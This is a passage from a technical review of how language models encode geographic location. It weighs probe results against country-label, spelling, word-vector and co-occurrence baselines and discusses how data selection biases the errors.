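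A fair comparison shuffles the codes between provinces and keeps each province's places together. Four of the six assignments give an *I* of at least 0.67, so the p-value is also 0.67, and the result is consistent with chance. Real neurons also vary within provinces. The analyst can therefore split each value into the province's average and the place's deviation from it, shuffle only the averages, and recompute *I*. If the original *I* is still high compared with the shuffled values, then neighbouring provinces have similar values, or a pattern inside the provinces continues across their borders. The province names alone would not produce either.

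This works for Italy but not for the other two areas in the study, where the prompts used only four region names each. Four averages have 24 possible arrangements, so no p-value can fall below 1/24 (about 0.04), and no neuron could meet the study's criterion of 0.01.

For the British and American places, the remedy is to drop the region name. It was included to resolve ambiguous place names, so researchers could instead limit the test to names that belong to one well-known place, or end every British prompt with "United Kingdom" so that the added text is constant. They could also keep the original prompts and average only over the tokens of the place name. Mistral processes text from left to right, so the vectors for "Loughborough" in "Loughborough, England" contain nothing from the word "England". But this is equivalent to dropping the region name, so ambiguous names would still be ambiguous.

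### Patterns that follow no named region

De Sabbata and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They expected the region names to make values similar within the named areas, and reasoned that clusters at a different scale would suggest that the model links place names to broader or narrower geographical concepts. They found several such clusters.

The layer-15 neuron with high values in East Anglia and the East Midlands has low values in London, Birmingham, Liverpool and Manchester. The prompts for all these places ended in "England", so the region name cannot account for the difference. The autoencoder feature for southern Italy covers many provinces whose names share no wording. It would very probably pass a test that shuffles the averages among provinces, because southern provinces adjoin one another. For patterns that match a named area, such as the feature for Wales, the region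 name could still be the explanation.

These examples show that not every spatial pattern in the study merely repeats the wording of the prompts. They are much weaker evidence against region labels in general. Southern Italy has its own name, the Mezzogiorno, and newspapers, economists and historians write about it as a unit. A model could learn from such text that Lecce and Cosenza belong to the Mezzogiorno without any information about where either city lies. The neurons whose values rise gradually from north to south are harder to explain with a single label, but several overlapping labels of different strengths could look like a gradient on a map with thousands of points. The contrast within England could reflect the size of the places or the spelling of their names.

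It is also unclear how common such patterns are. The study presents a handful of examples from the 1,841 neurons that passed but does not count how many have patterns that cross or subdivide the named regions. Running the province shuffle on all the Italian maps would provide that count.

### How a probe can build latitude from countries

Probes are open to the same objection even when the prompt contains only the place name. Gurnee and Tegmark expected real language models to have nearly independent country features like those in their thought experiment, from which a probe can assemble coordinates. Let 1_c be 1 for places in country *c* and 0 for all others, and let φ_c be the average latitude of that country's training places. The probe then predicts

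$$\widehat{\text{latitude}} = \sum_c \varphi_c \, 1_c .$$

The probe assigns latitudes of roughly 61° to Norway, 43° to Italy and 0° to Kenya, which puts the three countries in the right order from north to south. But it assigns 61° to both Bergen and Tromsø, although Tromsø is about nine degrees further north.

The country-mean predictor that Barenholtz tested is this formula with every place's country identified correctly. The table compares it with the probes on 6,690 test places, listing latitude before longitude. For the within-continent and within-country correlations, Barenholtz subtracted each continent's or country's average from both the predictions and the true coordinates, then correlated what remained.

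| Predictor | R² | Within-continent correlation | Within-country correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, layer 0 | 0.49 / 0.56 | 0.36 / 0.14 | 0.10 / 0.05 |
| Pythia-2.8B, layer 24 | 0.76 / 0.79 | 0.64 / 0.33 | 0.20 / 0.12 |
| Llama-2-7B, layer 24 | 0.88 / 0.88 | 0.80 / 0.50 | 0.35 / 0.23 |
| Country-mean predictor | 0.96 / 0.97 | 0.92 / 0.82 | 0 by construction |

The country-mean predictor has an unfair advantage over the probes because it is given each place's country, while the language model must work out the country from the name. Its higher score therefore does not prove that the probes rely on country labels. But a model with only country labels, some of them wrong, could reach an R² of 0.88. Knowing the country is even enough to order places within continents, which looks like finer geography. Country averages achieve a correlation of 0.92 for latitude within continents, compared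 with Llama's 0.80.

The within-country correlations are the better test, because country labels alone score zero on them. Llama's correlations of 0.35 for latitude and 0.23 for longitude are low but well above the values at layer 0, so the network's processing adds some order within countries. The predictions explain about 12% of the within-country variance in latitude and 5% in longitude.

A low within-country correlation is not conclusive on its own, because a genuine but blurred map would also order nearby places badly. With an R² of 0.88, errors make up 0.12 of the total variance, while real differences within countries make up 0.04 for latitude and 0.03 for longitude. If the predictions were true positions plus random errors of equal size everywhere, the within-country correlations would be roughly √(0.04/0.16), or 0.5, for latitude and √(0.03/0.15), or 0.45, for longitude. The observed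 values are lower, especially for longitude. The Llama-2-7B probe therefore does worse within countries than a uniformly blurred map with the same overall accuracy would, which suggests that country labels play a large role. However, the gap is moderate, and real errors are not uniform, since a town assigned to the wrong continent can be off by thousands of kilometres.

### Removing the country from the activations

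Barenholtz also removed country identity from the activations directly. Each place gets a code with one entry per country, 1 for its own and 0 for the rest, and a ridge regression fitted on the training places predicts each activation from this code. Since the code contains only the country, the prediction is close to the average activation of that country's training places. Barenholtz subtracted the prediction from each activation, leaving what distinguishes a place from others in its country, and trained a new probe on this remainder.

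The subtraction removed between a fifth and a quarter of the variance of the activations, but it cut R² to 0.01 or less in both Llama-2-7B and Pythia-2.8B. However, the correlation within countries rose from 0.35 to 0.55 for latitude and from 0.23 to 0.53 for longitude in Llama, and it rose to 0.47 for latitude and 0.49 for longitude in Pythia.

The R² of about 0.01 and the correlation of more than 0.5 are consistent, because the R² covers all the variance and the correlation covers only the variance within countries. After the subtraction, the average activation is about the same for every country, so a linear probe's average prediction is too. The probe can then explain only differences within countries, which are 4% of the variance in latitude and 3% of that in longitude. A correlation of 0.55 corresponds to about 30% of the variance within countries, and 30% of 4% is 0.012. For longitude,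 the same calculation gives 0.008.

The fall in R² shows that almost all of the original score came from telling countries apart. It does not show how the model stores the differences between countries, because even a perfect map would fail this test. Subtracting each country's average activation from a perfect map would remove the position of the country's centre and leave an R² of at most 0.04. The correlation within countries would be 1 for a perfect map and 0 for pure country labels. The observed values are near the middle, so the activations contain real information about where places lie within their countries, though much less than an accurate map would.

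The rise from 0.35 to 0.55 probably reflects what each probe had to learn. The original probe minimised total squared error, nearly all of which depends on getting the country right. Its weights therefore served mainly to separate countries, and could misplace towns within a country as a side effect. For instance, the probe might place a Texas town with Spanish associations too far south because those associations usually indicate Mexico. Once the country averages were removed, a new probe could use its weights for differences within countries.

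The subtraction helped, since it uses the true country of every test place as well. The higher correlations show that the activations hold information about a place's position relative to the rest of its country, but not that a single linear probe, or a later layer of the model, could combine this information with the country to recover the place's full position.

### Countries are areal units too

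The result depends on using countries as units. Barenholtz's test places fall under 273 country labels, far more than there are sovereign states, so the labels must include territories or other divisions. Splitting units can only raise the share of variance between them, and using provinces instead of countries would raise it above 0.96. If every place were its own unit, the share would be 1 and the comparison would be meaningless.

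Places within large countries can also differ most in location, so Russia, Canada, the United States and Brazil can weigh heavily in a pooled within-country correlation. In these countries, state or province labels would produce much of the same order as a map. For example, a model that encodes only a town's state, such as California or Maine, will get the town's longitude within the United States roughly right. Some names in the data include the label, as in "Iowa's Dallas County". A within-country correlation of 0.55 therefore rules out country labels as the whole explanation, but it does not rule out state or province labels.

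The remedy is to repeat the analysis with smaller units. A province-mean predictor would show how much of the within-country order can be explained by province labels, and removing province identity from the activations would show whether any order remains. Barenholtz did not analyse the separate United States dataset, where the matching baseline is a state-mean predictor. Without that baseline, Llama-2-70B's R² of 0.864 on American places is hard to interpret, because states probably account for most of the variation in coordinates there too.

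Mennis recommends comparing several sets of zones in this way, but warns against requiring a result to hold for all of them. A pattern that appears at one scale and disappears at another may indicate the scale of the underlying process. If the geographical order in a model's representations remains after differences between countries are removed, but disappears after differences between provinces are removed, the model's geographical knowledge probably extends only to about the province level.

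### A mesh of regions at several scales

With enough labels at enough scales, the difference between region membership and position begins to blur. A model that registers a town's continent, country, province and district has narrowed its location down considerably. Gurnee and Tegmark conjectured that the natural form of a model's geography is something close to this, which they called a "discretized hierarchical mesh". The model would have reference points at several levels of detail and represent each place as a weighted combination of the nearest points at every level:

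$$a(p) \approx \sum_{\ell} \sum_{k} \alpha_{\ell k}(p)\, v_{\ell k} .$$

Here *a*(*p*) is the activation for place *p*, *v*_ℓk is the direction for reference point *k* at level ℓ, and α_ℓk(*p*) is its weight for that place. Nested region labels are the special case in which each place has a weight of 1 for one region at each level and 0 for the others. In a mesh the weights are graded, so a town halfway between two reference points has equal weights for both.

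The two possibilities differ at borders. With nested labels, Strasbourg belongs to Europe, France and Alsace, while Kehl, just across the Rhine, belongs to Europe, Germany and Baden. Strasbourg would then share more labels with Brest, about 900 kilometres away on the Atlantic, than with Kehl. In a mesh whose points are placed without regard to borders, Strasbourg and Kehl would have almost the same weights. Researchers could test this by comparing pairs of towns that are equally far apart, some on the same side of a border and some on opposite sides. Similarity should drop suddenly at the border with nested labels but not with a mesh. Borders without a change of language, such as the one between Germany and Austria, would be the most useful, because otherwise a difference in vocabulary could cause the same drop.

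The existing evidence fits both explanations. Features for Wales and for all of southern Italy are what one would expect from regions at several scales, and the order that remains within countries could come from graded weights or from province labels. Gurnee and Tegmark expected larger models to add more reference points, finer levels such as city neighbourhoods, and more accurate weights. They also suggested examining copies of a model saved during training to find out whether separate regional features combine into a coherent geometry at a particular point in training or gradually.

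## Spelling and word associations

A model has to derive information about location from text, whether it stores that information as region labels or graded weights. Some of it is in the letters of a place's name, which a predictor can use without a language model. The rest has to come from the sentences in which the name appeared during training. Researchers have measured how well each source predicts location on its own.

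### Location in the letters of a name

Place names preserve the languages of the people who coined them. In English place names, the ending "-ton" comes from the Anglo-Saxon *tun*, an enclosed space, and "-by" comes from a Scandinavian word for a settlement. Scandinavians settled mainly in the north and east of England, so "-by" indicates a region as well as a country.

Dalvean (2023), in *A Stochastic Analysis of the Linguistic Provenance of English Place Names*, compared 18,799 English names with 84,687 names from ten other countries or regions, including Wales, Norway and ancient Rome. Dalvean described each name by 263 simple variables, most of which record whether a particular letter is in one of the first four or last four positions. The algorithm was not given a list of endings, but it found that a name ending in "-ton" is very likely to be English. Nine of the ten names it rated most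 typically English have this ending. The task was easier than a probe's because Dalvean had removed every name that occurs in more than one country.

Other names include the region, like "Iowa's Dallas County" in the world data, and names in the New York data can include a borough or a number.

### The spelling floor

Garg tested how well spelling alone predicts a place's location. The only inputs are counts of each run of two to four characters in the name. "Derby" contains "de", "er", "rb", "by", "der", "erb", "rby", "derb" and "erby". A regression gives each run one weight for latitude and another for longitude, so "by" might shift a prediction towards northern England or Denmark, and "iowa" towards Iowa. Garg also fitted two nonlinear predictors and chose among the three using a validation set drawn from the training names. Garg used the same strings and train-test split as the original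 study, so the scores are directly comparable.

Garg calls the result a floor, although a probe can score below it. A probe's score then needs an upper reference point too, the ceiling, which is the best score that anyone could reach from the full input. The share of the range between them that a probe recovers is

$$U = \frac{R^2_{\text{probe}} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}} .$$

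With the ceiling set to 1, Llama-2-70B recovers (0.91 − 0.61)/(1 − 0.61) = 0.77 of the range on world places.

| Places | Spelling floor (95% interval) | Llama-2-7B, R² / share | Llama-2-70B, R² / share |
|---|---|---|---|
| World | 0.61 (0.59 to 0.62) | 0.88 / 0.70 | 0.91 / 0.77 |
| United States | 0.46 (0.44 to 0.48) | 0.80 / 0.63 | 0.86 / 0.75 |
| New York | 0.33 (0.29 to 0.37) | 0.22 / −0.17 | 0.36 / 0.04 |

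Both reference points are uncertain. Nobody can compute the true ceiling, because predicting a town's location from its name takes knowledge that the training names do not supply. Garg's choice of 1 is the highest possible value, so it can only understate a positive share. The floor is probably too low, since a better predictor could extract more information from the same letters, and a higher floor would reduce the share. The floor also depends on the number of training names, because a spelling predictor trained on a complete gazetteer could memorise every place's location.

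Despite these doubts, spelling cannot explain the published scores for the world and the United States. Even if the true floor for world places were 0.75, the 70B model would still recover 0.64 of the range. But the probes' gain over spelling need not come from a map, since a model that recognises each name's country could recover the same share.

For New York, however, the 70B model's 0.36 lies inside the floor's confidence interval and the 7B model's 0.22 lies below it, so a predictor that uses only the letters in each place's name does as well as either model. Garg points out that the improvement with model size, which Gurnee and Tegmark found promising, may just reflect better use of borough names and numbers.

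A score near the floor does not prove that the probe relies on spelling either, because the activations might contain different information that predicts location about equally well. A researcher could test this by fitting one regression on both the letter counts and the activations, then checking whether it predicts location better than the letter counts alone. Garg uses this kind of comparison on an artificial statistics problem, and it would work well for New York. Until someone shows that adding the activations improves the prediction, the New York scores are not evidence of a city map.

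### Maps from word counts

Louwerse and Zwaan (2009), in *Language Encodes Geographical Information*, tested the idea that "cities that are located together are debated together". They used the 50 largest US cities, with a few included by mistake, and samples from three mid-1990s newspapers. Counting joint mentions is unreliable in a small sample, because Memphis and Nashville, for example, may never share a paragraph. They therefore used latent semantic analysis, which compresses a table of words and paragraphs into a vector of 300 numbers for each word. Two cities get similar vectors if they appear among similar words, even if they never appear together.

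They then used a scaling algorithm to place the 50 cities on a plane so that similar cities lay close together. They used the true coordinates only at the end, to compare the result with a real map. The correlation was 0.53 for the *Wall Street Journal*, 0.43 for the *Los Angeles Times* and 0.28 for the *New York Times*. These maps are poor, but they are evidence of layout, because no probe was trained on the true coordinates. *Spatial representations without spatial computations* (2022) points out that such a method recovers only relative positions. The result might be upside down or mirrored, and the text statistics would not show it.

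In *Representing Spatial Structure Through Maps and Language* (2012), Louwerse and Benesh applied the approach to *The Hobbit* and *The Lord of the Rings*. Joint mentions of cities in the novels predicted the cities' longitude and latitude in Middle-earth. When asked to estimate the locations, people who had read the books and people who had memorised a map gave similar answers, but the word statistics predicted the readers' estimates better.

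Both studies left open which property of the text produces the map. Nearby cities might share vocabulary, or people might mention them together more often. Avery, Goldstone and Jones (2020), in *Reconstructing Maps from Text*, separated these explanations with artificial text. They invented maps of 20 cities and wrote statements about every pair, such as "A is north of B". In one condition, each statement occurred equally often in a corpus of 10,000 statements. In the other, statements about nearby cities occurred more often. They trained four standard word-vector or word-count methods on each corpus.

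When nearby cities appeared together more often than distant ones, 23 of the 24 combinations of method, map and type of statement reproduced the map significantly. When nearby and distant cities appeared together equally often, only 2 of the 24 did, even though the statements gave the same directions. GloVe, a widely used method for computing word vectors, had a correlation of 0.88 with the randomly scattered map in the first condition and 0.06 in the second. These methods are based on which words occur together, not on what a sentence means.

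Avery and colleagues also tested a model that stores every statement separately and compares cities by retrieving the statements about them. It reproduced the maps from the equal-frequency text as well. A method that can combine the statements can therefore recover the cities' positions from their content. A language model uses word order and context, so it could in principle learn location this way too, and the word-vector results do not limit what it can learn.

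The first modern language models had no clear advantage over word vectors in locating cities. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*, by Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard, used 3,527 cities with at least 100,000 inhabitants and measured how far a probe reduced the error in kilometres compared with a probe trained on shuffled coordinates. With a nonlinear probe, the reduction was 67% for Word2Vec, which computes one fixed vector per word, and 59% for a large version of BERT, the best of the five language models tested. With a linear probe, BERT was slightly ahead, with 56% against 50% for Word2Vec. The average errors were 2,500 to 5,000 kilometres. The paper suggested that many small associations add up to a rough map. For example, people often write about the bridge between Copenhagen and Malmö, although the two cities are in different countries.

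Larger models soon located cities more accurately. *Are Large Language Models Geospatially Knowledgeable?* (2023) reports a mean error of 2,612 kilometres for Word2Vec. With one style of prompt, two sizes of LLaMA had mean errors of 1,082 and 864 kilometres, but they gave coordinates for only 84% and 89% of the cities. Gurnee and Tegmark did not test word vectors on their own places. *Do LMs Represent Space and Time?*, a newsletter post about their study, called the result unsurprising given the earlier work and asked for older models as baselines.

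### Word vectors on the same places

Barenholtz supplied that baseline in 2026, using the original world data and static word embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector whatever its context. Barenholtz averaged the vectors of the words in each name and trained the usual ridge regression on the averages, without using a language model. R² was 0.50 with GloVe, 0.56 with Word2Vec and 0.59 with fastText, compared with 0.88 to 0.91 for Llama-2.

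Averaged word vectors are therefore far from matching a modern language model. They score 0.50 to 0.59, below the spelling baseline of 0.61, though the comparison is inexact because the word-vector scores exclude the 8% to 15% of places with no word in the vocabulary. The two baselines also overlap, because several hundred names may contain "Iowa" or "County", and a regression can learn where those names lie from the repeated word, whatever its associations. Repeating the regression with a random vector for each word would show how much of the word-vector score comes from repetition alone.

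Averaged vectors also cannot distinguish between places that share a name. In the database used in *Do We Still Need Gazetteers in the Era of LLMs?* (2026), 17.1% of the 51,249 names refer to more than one place, and 55.6% of the American names refer to several places within the United States. A single vector for "Lancaster" mixes all the Lancasters. GloVe also ignores capital letters, so the French city of Nice has the same vector as the adjective.

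To remove this handicap, Barenholtz used Wikipedia2Vec, which has a separate vector for each Wikipedia article. Training fits an article's vector to predict both the words around links to that article and the other articles connected to it by links. The vector for Lancaster in Pennsylvania therefore reflects only what people write about that Lancaster, but like any other static embedding, it does not change with context. The table covers the 5,984 test places that have such a vector.

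| Source of the vectors | R² (latitude / longitude) | Median error |
|---|---|---|
| GloVe, average over words | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km |
| Wikipedia2Vec, average over words | 0.61 / 0.66 | 2,879 km |
| Wikipedia2Vec, article | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km |

Identifying the right place raises R² from about 0.63 to 0.79, with the same training text and kind of vector. That is level with Pythia-2.8B, with a difference of 0.00 (95% interval −0.09 to 0.05).

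Representations with equal R² can still carry different amounts of information. Pythia's median error is less than half that of the article vectors. Since R² depends on squared errors, a few very large errors can offset many accurate predictions. Pythia apparently places most towns fairly well but puts some on the wrong continent, perhaps because it misidentifies the name. The article vectors cannot make that mistake, but their typical prediction is much less precise. Llama-2-7B does better on both measures, and its median error is less than a third of that of the article vectors.

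The comparison also favours the baseline in other ways. Barenholtz gives the baseline the identity of every place, which a language model must work out from the name. The article vectors and the dataset both come from Wikipedia. Wikipedia's links often connect a town to its neighbours and its district, so training on them may provide more explicit geography than training on ordinary prose. Barenholtz therefore uses the vectors to show that fixed associations can support most of the probe's performance once the place is known, not as a fair competitor to a language model.

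In other respects the baseline is too weak. Llama-2 was trained on far more text than English Wikipedia, and its activations have 4,096 dimensions, compared with the baseline's 300. The difference in dimensions matters little, since Llama's activations still score 0.86 and 0.87 on the places covered by GloVe when Barenholtz reduces them to 300 principal components. The amount of text could matter more. Training article vectors on the same text as the language model would show how much of Llama's lead comes from computation and how much from its additional training text.

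### Words that track longitude

To examine how word associations can predict a coordinate, Barenholtz took 15,923 frequent words, left out obvious geographical terms, and measured how similar each word's GloVe vector was to the averaged vector of each place name. Barenholtz then correlated each word's similarities with the places' latitude and longitude.

Places further east are closer to British spellings, such as "learnt", "organising" and "centred". Places further west are closer to "ucla", "purdue" and "anaheim", which belong to American universities and cities. British spelling correlates with longitude because it is common in Britain, India and Australia, which all lie east of the Americas. Places further south are closer to "mozambican", "madagascar" and "dengue". Places further north are closer to words such as "theorem", "xerox" and "caterpillar", which Barenholtz does not try to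 interpret. Individual words reach correlations of up to 0.45, but they are the extremes from a large vocabulary, so the list only illustrates the mechanism.

Barenholtz also removed groups of words from the averaged vectors by deleting the directions in which each group's vectors vary most. Deleting the directions for country names lowered R² for latitude by 0.095, compared with 0.032 for random words of similar frequency. Deleting the directions for words like "north" and "south" lowered R² no more than deleting those for random words. Most of the score remained in every case. The geographic information is spread over much of the vocabulary, and it is mainly regional.

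### Subtracting the associations from the activations

Barenholtz next tested how much of the geographic information in a language model's activations overlaps with these associations. The test used a regression to predict each activation from the place's averaged word vector, then subtracted the prediction. A new probe was trained to predict coordinates from the remainder, which is linearly unrelated to the word vector. In Llama-2-7B, the subtraction removed a third or less of the activations' variance, but R² for predicting coordinates fell from 0.88 to between 0.27 and 0.39, depending on which word vectors were used. In Pythia-2.8B, it fell from 0.76 and 0.79 to between 0.20 and 0.29.

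Barenholtz ran two controls. The first removed the same share of variance along random directions, to test whether removing that much would damage any probe. The second repeated the procedure after assigning word vectors to the wrong places, to test whether the regression itself caused the drop in scores. Neither control changed the scores much.

The drop looks like strong evidence that the model's geography consists largely of word associations. But a simple property of linear regression predicts almost all of it. Ignoring the ridge penalty and sampling error,

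$$R^2_{\text{remainder}} = R^2_{\text{both}} - R^2_{\text{static}} ,$$

where "both" is a probe that receives the activations and the word vectors together. Barenholtz found that adding the word vectors to the activations raises R² by at most 0.01, so for Llama the first term is about 0.88. The word vectors alone score between 0.47 and 0.59. The remainder should therefore score between 0.29 and 0.41, close to what Barenholtz observed, and the same calculation works for Pythia.

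The subtraction would therefore lower the score of a genuine map by the same amount. Suppose a model stored exact coordinates and nothing else. If word vectors explained half the variance of the coordinates, they would also explain half the variance of the map, and subtracting that half would cut R² from 1 to 0.5. The experiment shows that the activations contain nearly everything about location that a linear probe can find in the word vectors, but it cannot show how the activations represent that information.

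In a more informative variant of the experiment, Barenholtz removed country identity from Llama's activations and then removed the part of the remainder that GloVe could predict. The within-country correlations fell from 0.55 to 0.46 for latitude and from 0.53 to 0.39 for longitude. Much of the geographic order within countries is therefore absent from the averaged GloVe vectors, at least in linear form.

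### Why co-occurrence produces a map

Karkada and colleagues provide a theory of how associations turn into geometry. It starts from how often two words appear near each other. Let *P*ᵢⱼ be the probability that words *i* and *j* share a short stretch of text, and *P*ᵢ and *P*ⱼ the overall frequencies of the two words. If the words were unrelated, *P*ᵢⱼ would equal *P*ᵢ*P*ⱼ. The theory uses a normalised measure of the excess,

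$$M_{ij} = \frac{P_{ij} - P_iP_j}{\tfrac{1}{2}(P_{ij} + P_iP_j)} \approx \log\frac{P_{ij}}{P_iP_j} ,$$

which is positive for words that appear together more often than chance would produce.

The second step is an earlier result by some of the same researchers. Methods like Word2Vec in effect choose vectors so that the inner product of two words' vectors approximates their entry *M*ᵢⱼ in the table *M*. The leading principal components of the vectors are then the leading eigenvectors of *M*, the patterns that account for most of the table. Anyone who has the table can therefore compute the geometry without training a model.

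The third step is to assume that, for place names, *M*ᵢⱼ depends only on the distance between the two places. Karkada and colleagues call this translation symmetry, because shifting both places by the same amount leaves the value unchanged.

Suppose four towns lie at equal intervals along a road. Let *M* be 1 for a town with itself, 0.5 for adjacent towns, 0.25 for towns two steps apart and 0.125 for the two ends. After the average vector is subtracted, the first principal component has values in the proportions 2, 1, −1, −2, which puts the towns in their true order even though the only input was a table of word counts, not positions. The second component is U-shaped (1, −1, −1, 1), and the third zigzags (1, −2, 2, −1).

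A linear probe on the first component alone would explain 98% of the variance in the towns' positions, and adding the third would bring this to 100%. The U-shaped component does not help, because it has the same value at both ends of the road.

The same pattern holds for many evenly spaced places, where the components are waves. The longest waves have the largest amplitude, and each later component oscillates faster. On a flat region, the first components change slowly from one side to the other, so the places form a sheet in the space of vectors. The faster waves bend this sheet into further dimensions. Position is a sum of such waves, as in a Fourier series, so a linear probe can recover it. Karkada and colleagues prove that the squared error of the best probe shrinks at least as fast as *r*^(−1/*D*), where *r* is the number of components and *D* the number of spatial dimensions. On a map,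 *D* is 2, so halving this bound on the error takes about four times as many components.

For the 48 contiguous US states, the theory uses a table, *M*, whose entries fall exponentially with the distance between the centres of two states. Its leading components look like those from word vectors trained on Wikipedia, from a text-embedding model and from Google's language model Gemma 2 2B. In each case, the later components change faster.

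This supports the theory, but doesn't show which kind of similarity produces the waves. Karkada and colleagues chose the rate at which similarity declines with distance by eye, and report that the predicted patterns hardly depend on it. Any similarity that fades with distance, including similarity of spelling or climate, would therefore produce much the same waves. Co-occurrence is known to be the cause for word vectors, because their training uses nothing else, but for Gemma this is an inference. The prompt given to Gemma also asked for "the location of the US state", and the researchers left out Gemma's first component because it mainly separated two-token names, such as New York, from one-token names.

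### What happens without joint mentions

If the map depends on sentences that mention two places together, deleting those sentences should destroy it. Karkada and colleagues ran a similar test on months, whose vectors form a circle. They replaced the co-occurrence count of every pair of months with the value expected by chance, which made *M* zero for those pairs. The months still formed a circle in the right order.

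Other words had preserved the months' order. "Ski" is associated with December and "beach" with August, so each month's place in the year can be reconstructed from its seasonal vocabulary. Ten strongly seasonal words were enough to do this. In the theory, each word peaks in frequency at a particular time of year. Averaged over the year, the co-occurrence of any two words then depends only on the gap between their peaks. This pattern runs through thousands of words, so altering a few co-occurrence entries barely affects it.

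They expect the same for geography, with location taking the role of the season. This also explains an apparent conflict with the artificial corpora of Avery and colleagues, in which word vectors failed as soon as nearby cities were no longer mentioned together more often than distant ones. Those corpora contained only city names and relations such as "north of", so there was no regional vocabulary to make up for the missing joint mentions.

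This makes it hard to design a control. Removing all sentences that mention two cities would not remove the word associations that indicate where the cities are. A researcher would also have to remove the regional vocabulary, which would leave little text about places.

### The same waves in genetics

Geneticists saw these patterns earlier in maps of the principal components of genetic variation, and read the gradients and peaks as traces of ancient migrations. Novembre and Stephens (2008), in *Interpreting principal component analyses of spatial population genetic variation*, showed that such patterns can arise without migration. The blog post *Sines of expansion* (2008) summarises their argument that if genetic similarity simply falls with distance, the components will be sines and cosines. The same waves appear in genetic data from greenish warblers. The result does not rule out the migrations,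 but it makes these maps poor evidence for them.

The mathematics is the same as for word vectors. Plotting one wave against another gives looping curves called Lissajous figures. Novembre and Stephens note this connection, and Karkada and colleagues predict and find the same curves in the vectors for historical years. Frichot, Schoville and colleagues (2012), in *Correcting Principal Component Maps for Effects of Spatial Autocorrelation*, later built models that estimate genetic structure while correcting for the part due to local similarity.

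The same limit on inference applies to language models. Smooth components in the right order show that similarity falls with distance, but they look much the same whatever makes it fall, so they do not reveal a special mechanism for representing space. However, a smooth sheet of states in the right order is direct evidence that a model's geometry lays out places correctly, because that claim is about the geometry itself. The parallel is incomplete here, since migration was a separate historical claim that the waves could not support.

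### A rival to the map, or how a model learns one

Researchers draw opposite conclusions from these results. Barenholtz treats word associations and a map as competing explanations. If vectors that are the same in every context can support much of the same decoding, then decoding is not evidence of anything beyond associations. Barenholtz stresses that this does not show that language models lack world models. The part of Llama's lead that Barenholtz could examine comes mostly from sorting places into the right country, which richer associations should also improve.

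On the other reading, a model acquires its map by learning associations. Copenhagen and Malmö appear together in text because they are close together in the world. Location is the hidden cause of thousands of such regularities, so a system that compresses them efficiently will end up arranging places by location. The result is still a map, like one that a surveyor reconstructs from a table of distances. The theory of Karkada and colleagues supports this reading for layout, since it derives the layout from the associations.

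A study of a different task suggests that models may also come to rely less on how often words occur together as they train. *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models* (2025) examines how models learn to connect words with descriptions of the scene in which someone says them. At several points in training, it compares the strength of each connection with how often the word and the scene description had occurred together. In transformers, the design behind nearly all large language models, the connections followed these counts at first and later diverged from them. In LSTMs, an older design, they followed the counts more and more closely but hardly improved. The study did not test geography, but if models learn geography similarly, a match with word vectors early in training would be weak evidence about the finished model.

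Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a world model. A map that is nearly present in the co-occurrence counts may fail Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's condition that a world model be learned, but someone who cares only whether places are arranged correctly can ignore the map's origin. Word associations and a map also lead to different predictions for places whose associations conflict with their location. Cayenne, the capital of French Guiana, shares much of its administrative vocabulary with towns in France but lies on the coast of South America. Fixed associations should therefore place it closer to Europe than a map would. Réunion, the Falkland Islands and Hawaii offer similar tests.

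Text about Cayenne also mentions Brazil and the Amazon, so a correct prediction of its location would prove little by itself. It would be more informative to compare the language model with article vectors trained on the same text. If the vectors misplace towns like Cayenne and the language model does not, the model has combined its information in a way that fixed associations cannot match. A cleaner test would be to train a small transformer on the equal-frequency corpora of Avery and colleagues, where joint mentions carry no information about distance, so any map in its activations would have to come from what the sentences state.

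## Population density and name frequency

Nearby places tend to be similar in population and in how often they are mentioned in text. The towns around Manchester are large and well documented in English, whereas most settlements in the Bolivian lowlands are small and rarely appear in English text. If a language model's activations reflect a place's size or fame, they will vary by region even if the model has no information about location. Before any model runs, population and fame also affect which places researchers include and whether a name refers to one place or several.

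### Which places enter the data

Gurnee and Tegmark used a cut-off of 5,000 views on English Wikipedia to estimate which places a language model was likely to know. Because the cut-off is the same everywhere, places with more English readers are more likely to pass. A village in Devon may pass while a much larger Bolivian town fails, because the town's residents read about it in Spanish.

Ridge regression adds up squared errors over all training places, so a region with ten times as many places has roughly ten times the influence on the fit. A random test set has the same imbalance. Suppose 900 of 1,000 test places are in well-covered regions and each have an error of 400 kilometres, while the other 100 are elsewhere and each have an error of 4,000 kilometres. The median error is 400 kilometres and the mean is 760. Giving the two groups equal weight would raise the mean to 2,200 kilometres.

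The filter also makes the kind of place correlate with its location. In regions with little English coverage, mostly cities and famous sights pass the filter, while in Britain villages and railway stations do too. A probe could therefore use obscurity as a clue to location, for example by shifting its prediction towards Britain for anything that looks like a minor station. Gurnee and Tegmark warned that the surplus of British stations might introduce unwanted correlations.

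One of their own tests limits this worry. They trained probes without one of the less common kinds of place and tested them on that kind. They measured proximity error, the share of predicted points that lie closer to a place than its own prediction does. For the 70B model on world data, the average rose from 0.113 to 0.147, still far below the 0.5 expected from random guessing. The kind of place contributes some of the accuracy, but most of it carries over to kinds left out of training.

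### Where probes make their errors

In *On the Scaling Laws of Geographical Representation in Language Models*, Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot tested whether probe errors follow population or name frequency. They prompted models of many sizes from more than ten families with "Where is X in the world?" for nearly all the places in the original world dataset, then averaged the squared errors by country and by continent. Errors fell on every continent as models grew, but the gap between continents did not clearly narrow.

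To measure inequality between countries they used the Gini coefficient, which economists apply to incomes. For *N* countries with errors *x*ᵢ, its standard form is

$$G = \frac{\sum_i \sum_j |x_i - x_j|}{2N \sum_i x_i} ,$$

which is 0 when all countries have the same error and approaches 1 when a single country has all of it. The coefficient rose with model size, and Godey and colleagues concluded that larger models are more geographically biased.

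That conclusion depends on measuring inequality in relative terms. If the errors of two countries fall from 4 and 6 to 1 and 3, both improve by 3 and the gap between them stays at 2, yet the coefficient rises from 0.10 to 0.25. The finding means that errors fell by the largest proportion in well-located countries. Errors in poorly located countries may have fallen by just as much, or more, in absolute terms.

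For the Pythia models they could look for causes in the training text, which is public. They counted exact matches of country names in 3.5 million samples from the Pile, the corpus behind Pythia, and found 15 million matches covering 98% of the countries. They then correlated several properties with the squared error of each place:

| Property | Correlation with probe error |
|---|---|
| Population of the place | none |
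| Count of its country's name | mildly negative, not significant for the smallest model |
| Latitude | negative (southern places do worse), weakening as models grow |

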